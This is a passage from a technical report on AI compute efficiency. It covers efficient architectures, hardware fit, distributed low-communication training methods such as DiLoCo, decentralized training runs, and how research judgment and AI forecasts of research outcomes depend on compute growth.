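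An older design could therefore be faster despite doing more arithmetic. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) updated the 2015 ResNet, which uses ordinary convolutions, with newer training methods and a few small changes to its layers. One version matched EfficientNet-B6's accuracy of 84.0%. It used 1.8 times as many operations but trained 2.7 times faster on TPU-v3 chips and 3.3 times faster on Nvidia's V100. It also had 3.8 times as many parameters but needed less than half the memory.

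Depthwise layers explain only part of that gap, because EfficientNet-B6 also processed images with more than four times as many pixels. Bello and colleagues attribute the larger images to the scaling rule, which Tan and Le found using a small network and which enlarges images faster than is worthwhile for large networks. Short training runs can also mislead. When Bello and colleagues trained ResNets for 10 passes over the data, adding channels worked best, but after 350 passes, adding layers worked much better.

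*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that which network looks most efficient can depend on the measure used. EfficientNets gave the best accuracy for a given number of operations or parameters, but Swin Transformers, a family built on attention, gave the best accuracy at a given speed on a V100 GPU. Speed is also an imperfect measure, since it depends on the chip, the software and the programmer's skill. Operation counts are a reasonable guide within one family of networks, but can be badly misleading across different designs.

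### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that good ideas have repeatedly failed only because they didn't suit the chips people had. Researchers had most of the components of deep neural networks decades before the field accepted them, but ordinary processors were bad at the necessary matrix multiplication. Graphics chips, built for games and animation, turned out to be good at it. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

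Depthwise layers performed poorly partly because the available chips didn't suit them. Zhang and colleagues used simulations to search for chip designs and found one that would run EfficientNet with 6.4 times the TPU-v3's performance per watt. Software can also help by keeping the intermediate results of a whole block in the chip's own fast memory, which raises EfficientNet's operations per byte from between 13 and 35 to over 200.

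Luck is only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues point out that chipmakers can add arithmetic more cheaply than memory bandwidth, which is why the A100 needs more operations per byte than the TPU-v3. A method that reduces arithmetic but not data movement therefore tends to lose value with each generation of chips. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so designers mostly support methods that are already popular. A laboratory that can't buy new chips has to find methods that suit the ones it owns.

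### Ideas that came back in another form

Google's later EfficientNets kept depthwise layers only in the later stages of the network. According to *EfficientNetV2* (2021), replacing depthwise layers with ordinary convolutions in the early stages sped up training, but replacing them everywhere slowed it down. Ordinary convolutions require much more computation in the later stages because those stages have many more channels.

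Depthwise layers then returned in large vision networks for a different purpose. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, which uses 7 × 7 depthwise filters and leaves most of the arithmetic to dense pointwise layers. With 256 channels, the cost formula gives a saving of 41 times for 7 × 7 filters, compared with 8.7 times for 3 × 3. The larger filters also do more than five times as many operations per byte. *InceptionNeXt* (2023) attributes their appeal to the success of transformers, because a large filter covers a wide area of the image, somewhat as attention does. The ConvNeXt researchers found no benefit beyond 7 × 7, but *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports significant improvements from much larger filters in the same network.

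Low-precision arithmetic carried over to data centers more directly, because it saves memory and time there as well as on phones. Hooker noted in 2020 that some forms of it worked well but did not suit existing chips, and predicted that chipmakers would fix this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips and DeepSeek's 8-bit training have largely confirmed her prediction.

She expected the same for unstructured pruning, which sets the least important individual weights to zero. Howard and colleagues had warned that scattered zeros rarely make a network faster unless nearly all its weights are zero. Nvidia's chips came to support only a regular pattern of two zeros in every four weights. Pruning has influenced large language models much less than low precision has.

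### Cheaper attention

Researchers have also tried to make attention cheap enough for long texts, on small devices and in data centers. Linear attention, which several groups proposed around 2020, does without a growing key-value cache. It adds each token's key k and value v to a running table S:

S ← S + φ(k)vᵀ

Here φ is a simple function applied to the key. The model reads the table by multiplying it by φ(q), where the query q is the list of numbers that standard attention would compare with every key, so the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. If an attention head's keys and values have 128 numbers each, the table holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. A standard cache stores 256 numbers per token and outgrows the table after 64 tokens.

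The saving has a drawback, because a table of this size can keep at most 128 unrelated keys fully separate. Beyond that, memories of different tokens start to mix. Yi Tay and colleagues at Google found in 2022 that a leading form of linear attention improved much less with scale than the ordinary transformer.

Newer designs combine linear and full attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, use linear attention in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth, which removes about three-quarters of the cache on long texts. DeepSeek's V4, from 2026, instead alternates two kinds of compressed attention. Hybrids can still fail, as MiniMax found. It used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of a model released in January 2025, but went back to full attention for its M2 model that October. It said its larger hybrids had been worse at multi-step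 reasoning, a weakness that simpler tests had not revealed.

### Smaller models in data centers and on phones

After 2023, the companies with the most chips began to shrink their models too. In the Epoch AI newsletter *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimates that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, while GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish these numbers, so he inferred the newer models' sizes from their prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. His figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

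Erdil gives four reasons for the change, and three concern the cost of generating text. Demand from users rose sharply after ChatGPT, reasoning models write many tokens that users never see, and developers wanted to generate synthetic training data. The other reason is the switch to the Chinchilla law, which favors smaller models. He doesn't list a shortage of training compute. Developers were in fact spending extra training compute to save on serving, as the corrected Chinchilla law can illustrate:

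- A model half the balanced size can reach the same loss if it trains on about 2.5 times as much text, which takes 26% more training compute.
- Running it takes half as much compute per token. It therefore saves compute overall once it has processed about 1.6 times as many tokens as the larger model would have trained on.
- A model a quarter of the balanced size would need about 4.5 times the training compute, so it pays off only with far heavier use.

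Erdil also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, so the small models may have depended on large ones. He expected model sizes to grow again, and Liang's 2026 estimate of the size of the world's largest model suggests they did.

Small models also suit phones because a phone usually serves one person. It has to read every active parameter from memory for each new token, while a data center can share each read among many users. A phone that can read 60 gigabytes a second can run a model with 3 billion parameters at no more than 10 tokens a second if each parameter takes 16 bits, or 40 if each takes 4 bits. Apple's 2025 on-device model is about this size and stores most of its parameters in 2 bits each. Mixture of experts is less suitable for phones because even idle experts take up memory.

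In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) mentions many reports that open models running on modest consumer hardware are approaching the usefulness of late-2025 frontier models for programming, but he offers no measurements of his own. He argues that researchers should work on shrinking models that are already good enough instead of scaling up.

### What predicted success at scale

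Most of the ideas that carried over reduced data movement as well as arithmetic, kept the work in large matrix multiplications, and caused no greater loss of quality in larger models.

| Idea | Moves less data | Suits matrix units | Quality holds up at scale | Outcome in large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 depthwise layers | No | No | Yes | Mostly dropped, still useful on devices |
| Unstructured pruning | Partly | No | Unclear | Little used |
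| Low-precision arithmetic | Yes | Yes, once chips supported it | Yes, with care | Widely used |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the larger model's level | Widely used |
| Linear attention in every layer | Yes, on long texts | Yes | No | Replaced by hybrids |

The pattern comes from a handful of cases and is easier to see in hindsight. Mixture of experts is a partial exception. Dehghani and colleagues note that sending tokens to different experts adds overhead and makes batching harder, but the saving in arithmetic was large enough to outweigh both.

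Researchers could have checked two of the three conditions for depthwise layers in advance, using the layer's dimensions and the chip's specifications. Howard and colleagues warned in 2017 that having few operations was not enough, and *Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers* (2018) predicted that similar layers would use matrix units poorly. A laboratory with few chips can make the same calculations for its own ideas. It is much harder to predict whether quality will hold up at scale, as MiniMax found with its hybrids.

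## Training one model across distant computers

Chips that train one model together normally exchange data at every training step, so a developer with chips in several distant places has to reduce communication between them. If the chips could exchange much less data, a developer that can't get enough power or chips at one site could train a single model across several smaller sites.

### Traffic in ordinary training

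In data-parallel training, every site holds a full copy of the model. At each step, the sites split a batch of text, and each computes a gradient from its share, which is a list of numbers used to adjust the model's parameters. The sites then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical. They have to average at every step because the next gradient depends on the newly adjusted parameters.

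A gradient contains one number per parameter. At two bytes per number, the gradient of a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. If two sites train the model, each sends the other its gradient at every step. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) assumes that such a model takes 0.8 seconds per step, so the link would have to carry 200 gigabits a second to send the gradient in that time. In the paper's simulation, the chips need 222 gigabits a second to spend 95% of their time computing. Over a business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second, each exchange would take 16 seconds and the chips would be idle about 95% of the time.

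The total amount of data sent is also large. If the sites train on 200 billion tokens in batches of 2 million, they take 100,000 steps, and each site sends 2 petabytes.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let the copies drift apart between exchanges. Their method, whose name is short for distributed low-communication training, works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters θ and its own share of the training text.
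2. Each site trains alone for H steps with AdamW, the usual optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into adjustments) for language models.
3. Each site m subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to get Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them to get Δ.
5. An outer optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and applies it with momentum, so that earlier changes continue to have some effect:

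   v ← μv + Δ

   θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

6. Every site replaces its copy with the new θ and returns to step 2.

The running record v starts at zero, μ is usually 0.9, and η is the outer learning rate. For example, if η is 0.6 and a parameter starts at 1.00, site A might lower it to 0.90 and site B to 0.94, an average reduction of 0.08. Simple averaging would give 0.92, while DiLoCo lowers the parameter by 0.091, to 0.909. If the next round produces the same average reduction, momentum increases DiLoCo's step to 0.130. Douillard and colleagues found that simple averaging worked poorly.

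With H = 500, the sites in the earlier example still exchange 20 gigabytes, but only once every 400 seconds. Average traffic falls from 200 gigabits a second to 0.4, and each site's total traffic falls from 2 petabytes to 4 terabytes. However, the sites stop computing during each exchange, so they need a link of 8 gigabits a second to keep the pause to about 5% of computing time.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight workers, each representing a site. The table compares the model's perplexity (lower is better) under this method and other training methods.

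| Method | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Ordinary data-parallel training, eight times the batch | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than ordinary training with the same compute and time, while communicating 500 times less. But the last row shows that the same compute can produce a better model if training runs for longer. Adding workers brought diminishing returns. Going from 8 workers to 64 took eight times the compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

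### The penalty for more sites

Charles and colleagues tested whether DiLoCo works on larger models. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 sites that exchanged updates every 30 steps. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, regardless of the number of sites. They tuned the learning rates and batch size for each combination, then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary data-parallel training.

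| Parameters | 1 site | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Splitting training across sites degrades larger models less, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. With four sites, a model with 10 billion parameters degraded about as much as one with 2.4 billion, perhaps because Charles and colleagues did not tune the larger model directly.

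Even at a single site, DiLoCo beats ordinary training, because the outer momentum helps by itself. A fairer test of how much splitting hurts training therefore compares several sites with one site that also uses DiLoCo. Under the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted, making up for a 1% higher loss takes about 22% more compute. On that basis, reaching the same loss with eight sites instead of one takes 2.2 times as much compute at 35 million parameters and 1.3 times as much at 2.4 billion.

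Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much compute as training at one, and extrapolates to 6 times as much for 10,000 sites. Nobody has tested anything close to 10,000. A few large sites lose little by working together, but thousands of small ones would probably waste most of their compute.

Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic but need faster connections between sites, because the sites still have to exchange changes to every parameter. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, keeping the chips computing 95% of the time during ordinary training takes 324 gigabits a second for Llama 3.1 405B and 687 for DeepSeek-V3. Exchanging changes every 100 steps reduces these figures to 34 and 72.

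### Staggered, compressed and late exchanges

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but the sites still send the whole model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late, which does little harm if the delay is short. If the model in the 10-billion-parameter example is split into 25 fragments and each may take five steps to arrive, the link needs to carry 1.6 gigabits a second instead of 8, and the chips never have to stop. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones reduces the required rate to 0.4 gigabits a second.

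SparseLoCo, a later method, compresses the changes much further. It divides them into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits, 146 times less than the 131,072 it would take at 32 bits per number. Each site adds most of what it left out to its next set of changes, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets sent.

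In all these methods, every site waits for the slowest, so one slow or broken machine delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removed this requirement. A central program collects each fragment from whichever sites are ready and can proceed with only one site. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for more. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and a site that fails can rejoin later.

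In a test with eight groups of chips from two generations, the chips were busy only 84% of the time when the system waited for every group. Proceeding as soon as one group was ready raised this to 100% but lowered the model's average score on text tests from 54.4 to 51.4. With the brief wait, the chips stayed fully busy and the score was 55.3.

The Decoupled DiLoCo team also simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training used 58% of the available chip time for useful work, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups used 88%, and the models did about equally well on tests. The team used only thousands of real chips, and the largest model in its quality comparisons had 9 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a model with 12 billion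 parameters, trained across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, matched training in a single data center.

### The largest runs over the internet

Small companies have used these methods to train models on chips that belong to many owners. The table compares three of the largest runs with Marin, an open research project that trains in the usual way, on one cluster. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the 6ND formula.

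| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Roughly 200 B200s |
| Marin (2026, one cluster) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18.75 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 792 GB200 chips |

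Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo, and the training sites exchanged data every 100 steps as 8-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI, the sites computed for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 7, so they spent 84% of the time computing. Epoch AI rates the model about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained conventionally around the same time with a similar amount of compute.

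*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps using SparseLoCo, which reduced each participant's upload to about 2 gigabytes per round, from the 288 that 32-bit numbers would need. Because strangers could send useless or harmful updates, a program tested samples of the submissions to see whether they lowered the loss, and chose which ones to include.

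According to a rival company, about 70 contributors took part in training Covenant-72B. The batch size and number of steps imply that fewer than about 25 contributed to an average round. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require every participant to hold the whole model, so each contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which means a small professional server rather than a home computer.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an ordinary model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on several other tests, including HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it scored 80.6% against LLaMA-2's 84.3%. These results are encouraging, but the comparison favors Covenant-72B because LLaMA-2 came out in 2023, when public training data was worse. Consilience, despite its large number of parameters, scored 24.2% on MMLU,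 about what guessing would achieve on the test's four-choice questions.

Marin is a better guide to what an ordinary cluster could do in 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that a foundation donated the computing power and that pre-training was due to end on December 1. Based on the figures in Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), Marin planned to use nearly six times as much compute as Covenant-72B, on 11 server racks over about three months. Leading companies use far more compute. xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

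0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025 and began retraining it publicly in March 2026. The claim is hard to compare with others because the announcement gives neither test scores nor the number of training tokens, and the model's size shows little about how much training it received.

Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, describes a June 2026 run in which the company Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thousands of mixed chips, including gaming cards. Pluralis splits the model between machines, so no machine has to hold all of it. The machines must pass intermediate results to one another throughout training, but this communication shrinks relative to the arithmetic as models grow, because doubling a network's width doubles the data that passes between layers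 but quadruples the arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant computers than pre-training because machines can generate answers separately and need only occasional copies of the updated model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to help train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those doing the training. But Prime Intellect used a centralized cluster for its larger INTELLECT-3.

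### Data centers joined by private fiber

A large company that runs out of power at one site can also train a model across several sites, because it can afford its own cables to connect them. Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to connect its large AI data centers for the same purpose.

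Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a training run across 10 gigawatts of data centers at 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, connected by a 4,800 km network. The sites would train a 72-trillion-parameter model in 100 days, using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Each batch would contain 1.1 billion tokens and take about 5 seconds to process. With links of 6 million gigabits a second, the sites could exchange full gradients in 0.22 seconds, so training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site.

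The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. About $250 million of the network's cost is for laying cable, which the company would need anyway. DiLoCo could therefore save at most about $160 million, whereas wasting 1% of the servers' compute would cost $1.5 billion. A company with its own fiber has more reason to want training that tolerates failures than training that reduces traffic.

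The plan depends on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches had 63 million tokens. A batch of that size would take less than 0.3 seconds to process, and exchanging gradients after every batch could make training take about 80% longer. DiLoCo would then be much more useful.

Communication inside each data center also limits the size of training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data within and between chips makes three-month runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP inefficient with existing technology. The 10-gigawatt plan exceeds that limit and assumes that engineers have already solved this problem inside each data center.

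Even so, the calculation shows that a training run can be larger than any one site's power supply would allow. Smaller sites can be easier to supply, since American requests for more than 200 megawatts of grid power take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if those centers reduced their use for 22 hours a year. It still expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get the power, because extra sites require more permits and more complicated software, and add links that can fail. Splitting the run doesn't ease a national shortage of electricity, since 23 sites together need as much power as a single site doing the same training.

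### Pooling chips and adding compute

Decentralized training can combine existing chips, but it doesn't add to the world's supply of compute. A network can't perform more operations than the chips in it, and any operations used to train a shared model aren't available for other work. Enthusiasts claim that decentralized training both combines chips and provides new compute, and the two claims are easy to confuse.

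Pooling sites can still make the largest training run much bigger. Epoch AI counted AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025, while the largest data centers each had about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total. Suppose a developer has four equal sites and stops getting new chips. Using all four to train one model gives it four times the compute of a single site. If splitting the work wastes about 10%, as the results for 10 billion parameters suggest, effective compute rises 3.6-fold. When compute grows fourfold a year, an increase of that size takes about 11 months. But the developer can make this gain only once, and it has no chips left for experiments or users during the run.

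Better software can also recover chip time that would otherwise be wasted. In one test, Decoupled DiLoCo started with four groups of chips and temporarily added twelve more, as a developer might do with machines that are idle at night. Training took 62% as long as with the original four, compared with 80% for ordinary data-parallel training. Older chips can contribute in the same way. These gains help a developer who is short of chips, but they end when every chip is busy.

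The largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Fair Observer describes decentralized networks as closing the gap faster than either the United States or China, but they started very small and grew by recruiting more of the existing chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. In 100 days, a network that fast could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much compute as the frontier models of 2023 and 2024 took. Epoch AI thinks training much larger models over the internet is technically feasible, but doubts that these networks will gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

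## When research judgment learned during compute growth misleads

Research judgment, also called research taste, is the ability to tell, before the evidence is in, which ideas are worth testing. People develop it by seeing which ideas succeed, and AI systems can learn it from papers and records of experiments. Since about 2012, nearly all the successes have come while compute was growing fast. A researcher may therefore have learned that a certain kind of idea succeeds when it succeeds only if compute keeps growing, an error that has no practical effect until growth slows.

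### Rules that depend on growth

The table lists six common rules, the condition that made each one sensible, and the effect of a plateau.

| Rule | Condition | Effect of a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the method that improves fastest with scale | The larger scale arrives while the project still needs it | The method may never catch up in time |
| Ignore gains that are the same at every scale | More compute soon brings the same improvement | Small gains save months or years of waiting |
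| Wait for better hardware | Faster machines arrive before a long job would finish | Starting now is usually quicker |
| Treat data efficiency as secondary | Developers have more text than they can process | The need for text stops growing |
| Count operations and ignore memory and bandwidth | Arithmetic is what the chips are short of | Tuning methods to the existing chips pays off for longer |
| Judge an idea by its adoption at the frontier | Other laboratories will soon work at today's frontier scale | They may not reach that scale for decades |

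The rule about hardware has an exact limit. Suppose a job would take L years on today's machines and can't move to newer ones once it has started. If the available computing speed grows at a continuous rate g, a team that waits w years before starting will finish after

w + L × e^(−gw)

years. Waiting helps only if L is greater than 1/g, which is 8.5 months if speed grows 4.1-fold a year and 3.8 years if it grows 1.3-fold. For a two-year job, a team at the faster rate should wait about 9 months and will finish after 17. At the slower rate it should start at once.

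A plateau in compute doesn't reverse every rule learned during growth. A shortage of text eases when compute stops growing, but a developer that has already run short still has to change its habits. When text was plentiful, developers usually showed a model each text only once. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), models with 200 million parameters did best when a collection of medical papers was repeated 11 times and a collection of court decisions 12 times.

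Counting only operations was a poor guide even while compute grew. Depthwise layers in phone networks, for example, needed few operations but often ran slower than their operation counts suggested. A laboratory that keeps the same chips for years can tune its methods to them without a new generation of chips undoing the work. If the law capped operations, however, counting them would be the right guide.

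A method's adoption by leading AI companies is useful evidence for a laboratory that will soon reach their scale. A laboratory with a hundredth of the frontier's compute reaches today's frontier scale in 3.3 years if its compute grows 4.1-fold a year, but in 17.6 years if it grows 1.3-fold a year. At the slower rate, a laboratory that passes over methods no leading company uses could miss one that suits its own scale. Adoption is still a good sign for exact speed-ups and other gains that don't depend on scale.

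Numerical rules can also fail when training conditions change. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes a formula for the best learning rate, fitted to runs that used up to about 10 training tokens per parameter at the billion-parameter scale. When the researchers trained a model of that size on about 130 tokens per parameter, they chose a rate 3.6 times higher than the formula predicted. Runs with lower rates had looked better during the main phase of training and fell behind only at the end. The error would have had little effect in this case, since every run finished within 1% of the lowest loss. But a laboratory with fixed compute that trains smaller models for longer would also be using its old formulas outside the range they were fitted to.

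### Choosing between a method for today and one for later

Suppose method A is better today, but method B improves faster with scale and overtakes A at ten times today's compute. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, B overtakes A after ln 10 / ln g years, which is 1.6 years at 4.1-fold annual growth and 8.8 years at 1.3-fold.

A team has to choose one of the methods now for a model that it will train in T years. It thinks there is a probability p that compute will grow only 1.3-fold a year from now on, and otherwise expects 4.1-fold growth. If the team values every doubling of efficiency equally, and B's advantage follows a straight line on logarithmic scales, it should choose B when

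T × [(1 − p) × ln 4.1 + p × ln 1.3] > ln 10

The left side is the expected growth in the logarithm of compute, and the right side is the growth B needs. The table also shows the size of the gain, assuming B needs twice as much compute as A today. A gain below 1 means A is still better.

| Years until training | B's gain over A, 4.1× growth | B's gain over A, 1.3× growth | Choose B if the chance of a plateau is below |
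|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76× | 0.54× | Never choose B |
| 2 | 1.2× | 0.59× | 23% |
| 3 | 1.8× | 0.63× | 56% |
| 5 | 4.2× | 0.74× | 83% |
| 10 | 35× | 1.1× | Always choose B |

Two teams with the same forecast can therefore be right to choose differently. If both put the chance of a plateau at 50%, the team that will train its model two years from now should use A, and the team that will train five years from now should use B.

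The extra compute needed after a wrong choice also depends on the length of the project. For a model five years away, a team that chooses A because it expects a plateau will need 4.2 times as much compute as with B if the plateau doesn't come. If it chooses B and the plateau does come, it will need about 1.35 times as much as with A. For a model two years away, the factors are 1.2 for wrongly choosing A and 1.7 for wrongly choosing B.

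Researchers have often prepared for a plateau that didn't come. Sutton says most AI research has proceeded as if the available computation were constant, and researchers become psychologically committed to one approach. A developer who acted on CSET's 2022 forecast of a slowdown might have chosen A. Frontier training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, so B would have overtaken A in 17 months.

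The example leaves out some ways to reduce the risk. If switching methods is easy, the team can use A now and move to B once B becomes better, so the forecast matters most for choices that are hard to undo, such as a chip design or years of software built around one kind of network. A team that trains models throughout the project, rather than one at the end, should give more weight to early results. Its break-even times double, to 3.3 years at the faster rate and 17.6 years at the slower one. If compute stops growing, B never overtakes A.

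### Why past results don't reveal the condition

The belief that methods like B win and the belief that they win if compute grows predict the same results for every year in which compute grew. By Bayes' rule, no number of such results can change the odds between the two beliefs. Only results from a compute plateau, or an understanding of why B won, can separate them.

Citations and adoption make the problem worse because they build up over years. At 4.1-fold growth a year, frontier training compute increases more than a thousandfold in the five years after a paper appears. Researchers then judge the idea's importance partly by how it works at scales its authors could not test. An idea that helped only at the original scale will look like a mistake, even if it would have been the best choice for a laboratory that stayed at that scale.

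AI systems can inherit this bias through their training data. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to predict which of two ideas would do better, using labels from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by benchmark score. These models matched or outperformed frontier models. But such leaderboards generally don't hold compute fixed, so a method can win because its authors had more chips.

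Research from before the deep learning era gives some evidence about slower compute growth. At the pace of Moore's law, B would take 6.6 years to overtake A, yet general methods still won in Sutton's examples from chess and speech recognition. However, Sutton lists fields in which general methods eventually won, and doesn't count projects in which building in human knowledge was the right choice for the years the system was in use.

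### What people on fixed budgets can teach

Some researchers have worked under limits even while the field's compute was growing.

| Setting | What was limited | What kept growing | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic groups | Chips for experiments | The stock of published methods and models | Which gains show up at small scale |
| Phones | Power and memory for running a network | Compute for training it | How to save data movement as well as arithmetic |
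| The NanoGPT speedrun | Hardware, and the loss to reach | Ideas from the rest of the field | How gains shrink as people keep searching at one scale |
| Restricted laboratories such as DeepSeek | Access to the best chips | Their own compute, and their rivals' | How developers adapt to slower growth |

None of these is a real plateau. Academics also have reason to work on ideas that frontier companies might adopt, because those bring citations and jobs. DeepSeek's flagship training runs grew about threefold in the 16 months between V3 and V4, or 2.2-fold a year. That is slower than the frontier but much faster than 1.3-fold a year.

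The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small GPT-2 as quickly as possible, comes closest because its hardware and goal stay the same. Entrants must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text using one machine with eight H100s. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) report in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* that the training time fell from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under 3 minutes by May 2025, over 21 records. Training became more than fifteen times faster in about a year, far above the 1.57-fold yearly improvement that Patel and Han measured at fixed compute.

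A frontier laboratory could probably achieve less on a fixed budget than the contest results suggest. Entrants could tune everything to one small model and one machine, which can complete about 480 three-minute runs in a day. A frontier laboratory can repeat its largest run only a few times a year. Still, work at a fixed scale can produce methods that are useful more widely. The contest produced Muon, a training algorithm that DeepSeek later used for V4.

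### How well AI systems predict results

Several research groups have tested whether language models can predict how well research ideas will work before anyone tries them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and had models predict which idea in each pair would do better on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it access to earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after June 1, 2024. Models without the fine-tuning did no better than guessing.

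On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for majority votes of five experts, a difference of only seven pairs. It was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, so it had learned more than the outcomes of known papers. Wen and colleagues checked that it did not simply favor newer ideas, longer descriptions or famous laboratories. They did not check whether it favored ideas suited to growing compute, and their examples have no separate entry for the compute available.

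Newer models do better without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to solutions for eight machine learning competitions, then measured the effects. Claude Opus 5.5, the best predictor, was right about the direction of a change 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half the variation in results. All five models underestimated the size of large changes.

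Records of past experiments can help a language model predict which untested changes will work best. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,653 results from nine research settings, which had taken 171,862 H100-hours to produce. They asked Claude Opus 5 to rank untested changes and compared its ranking with the measured one. Records from the same setting raised the average correlation between the two rankings from 0.51 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. In a separate test on five pre-training settings, giving the model records from the other four settings raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

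One case shows how old results can mislead. Most records of changes involving Muon showed an improvement, so a simple method that averages the most similar past cases predicted that another Muon variant would help in a setting called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made the model worse. Claude Opus 5, working from the description alone, predicted the loss in performance almost exactly. A language model can therefore account for a changed condition that appears in its input. The five pre-training settings all used models with 100 to 190 million parameters, so they provide little evidence about what happens when compute changes.

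### How well AI systems choose experiments

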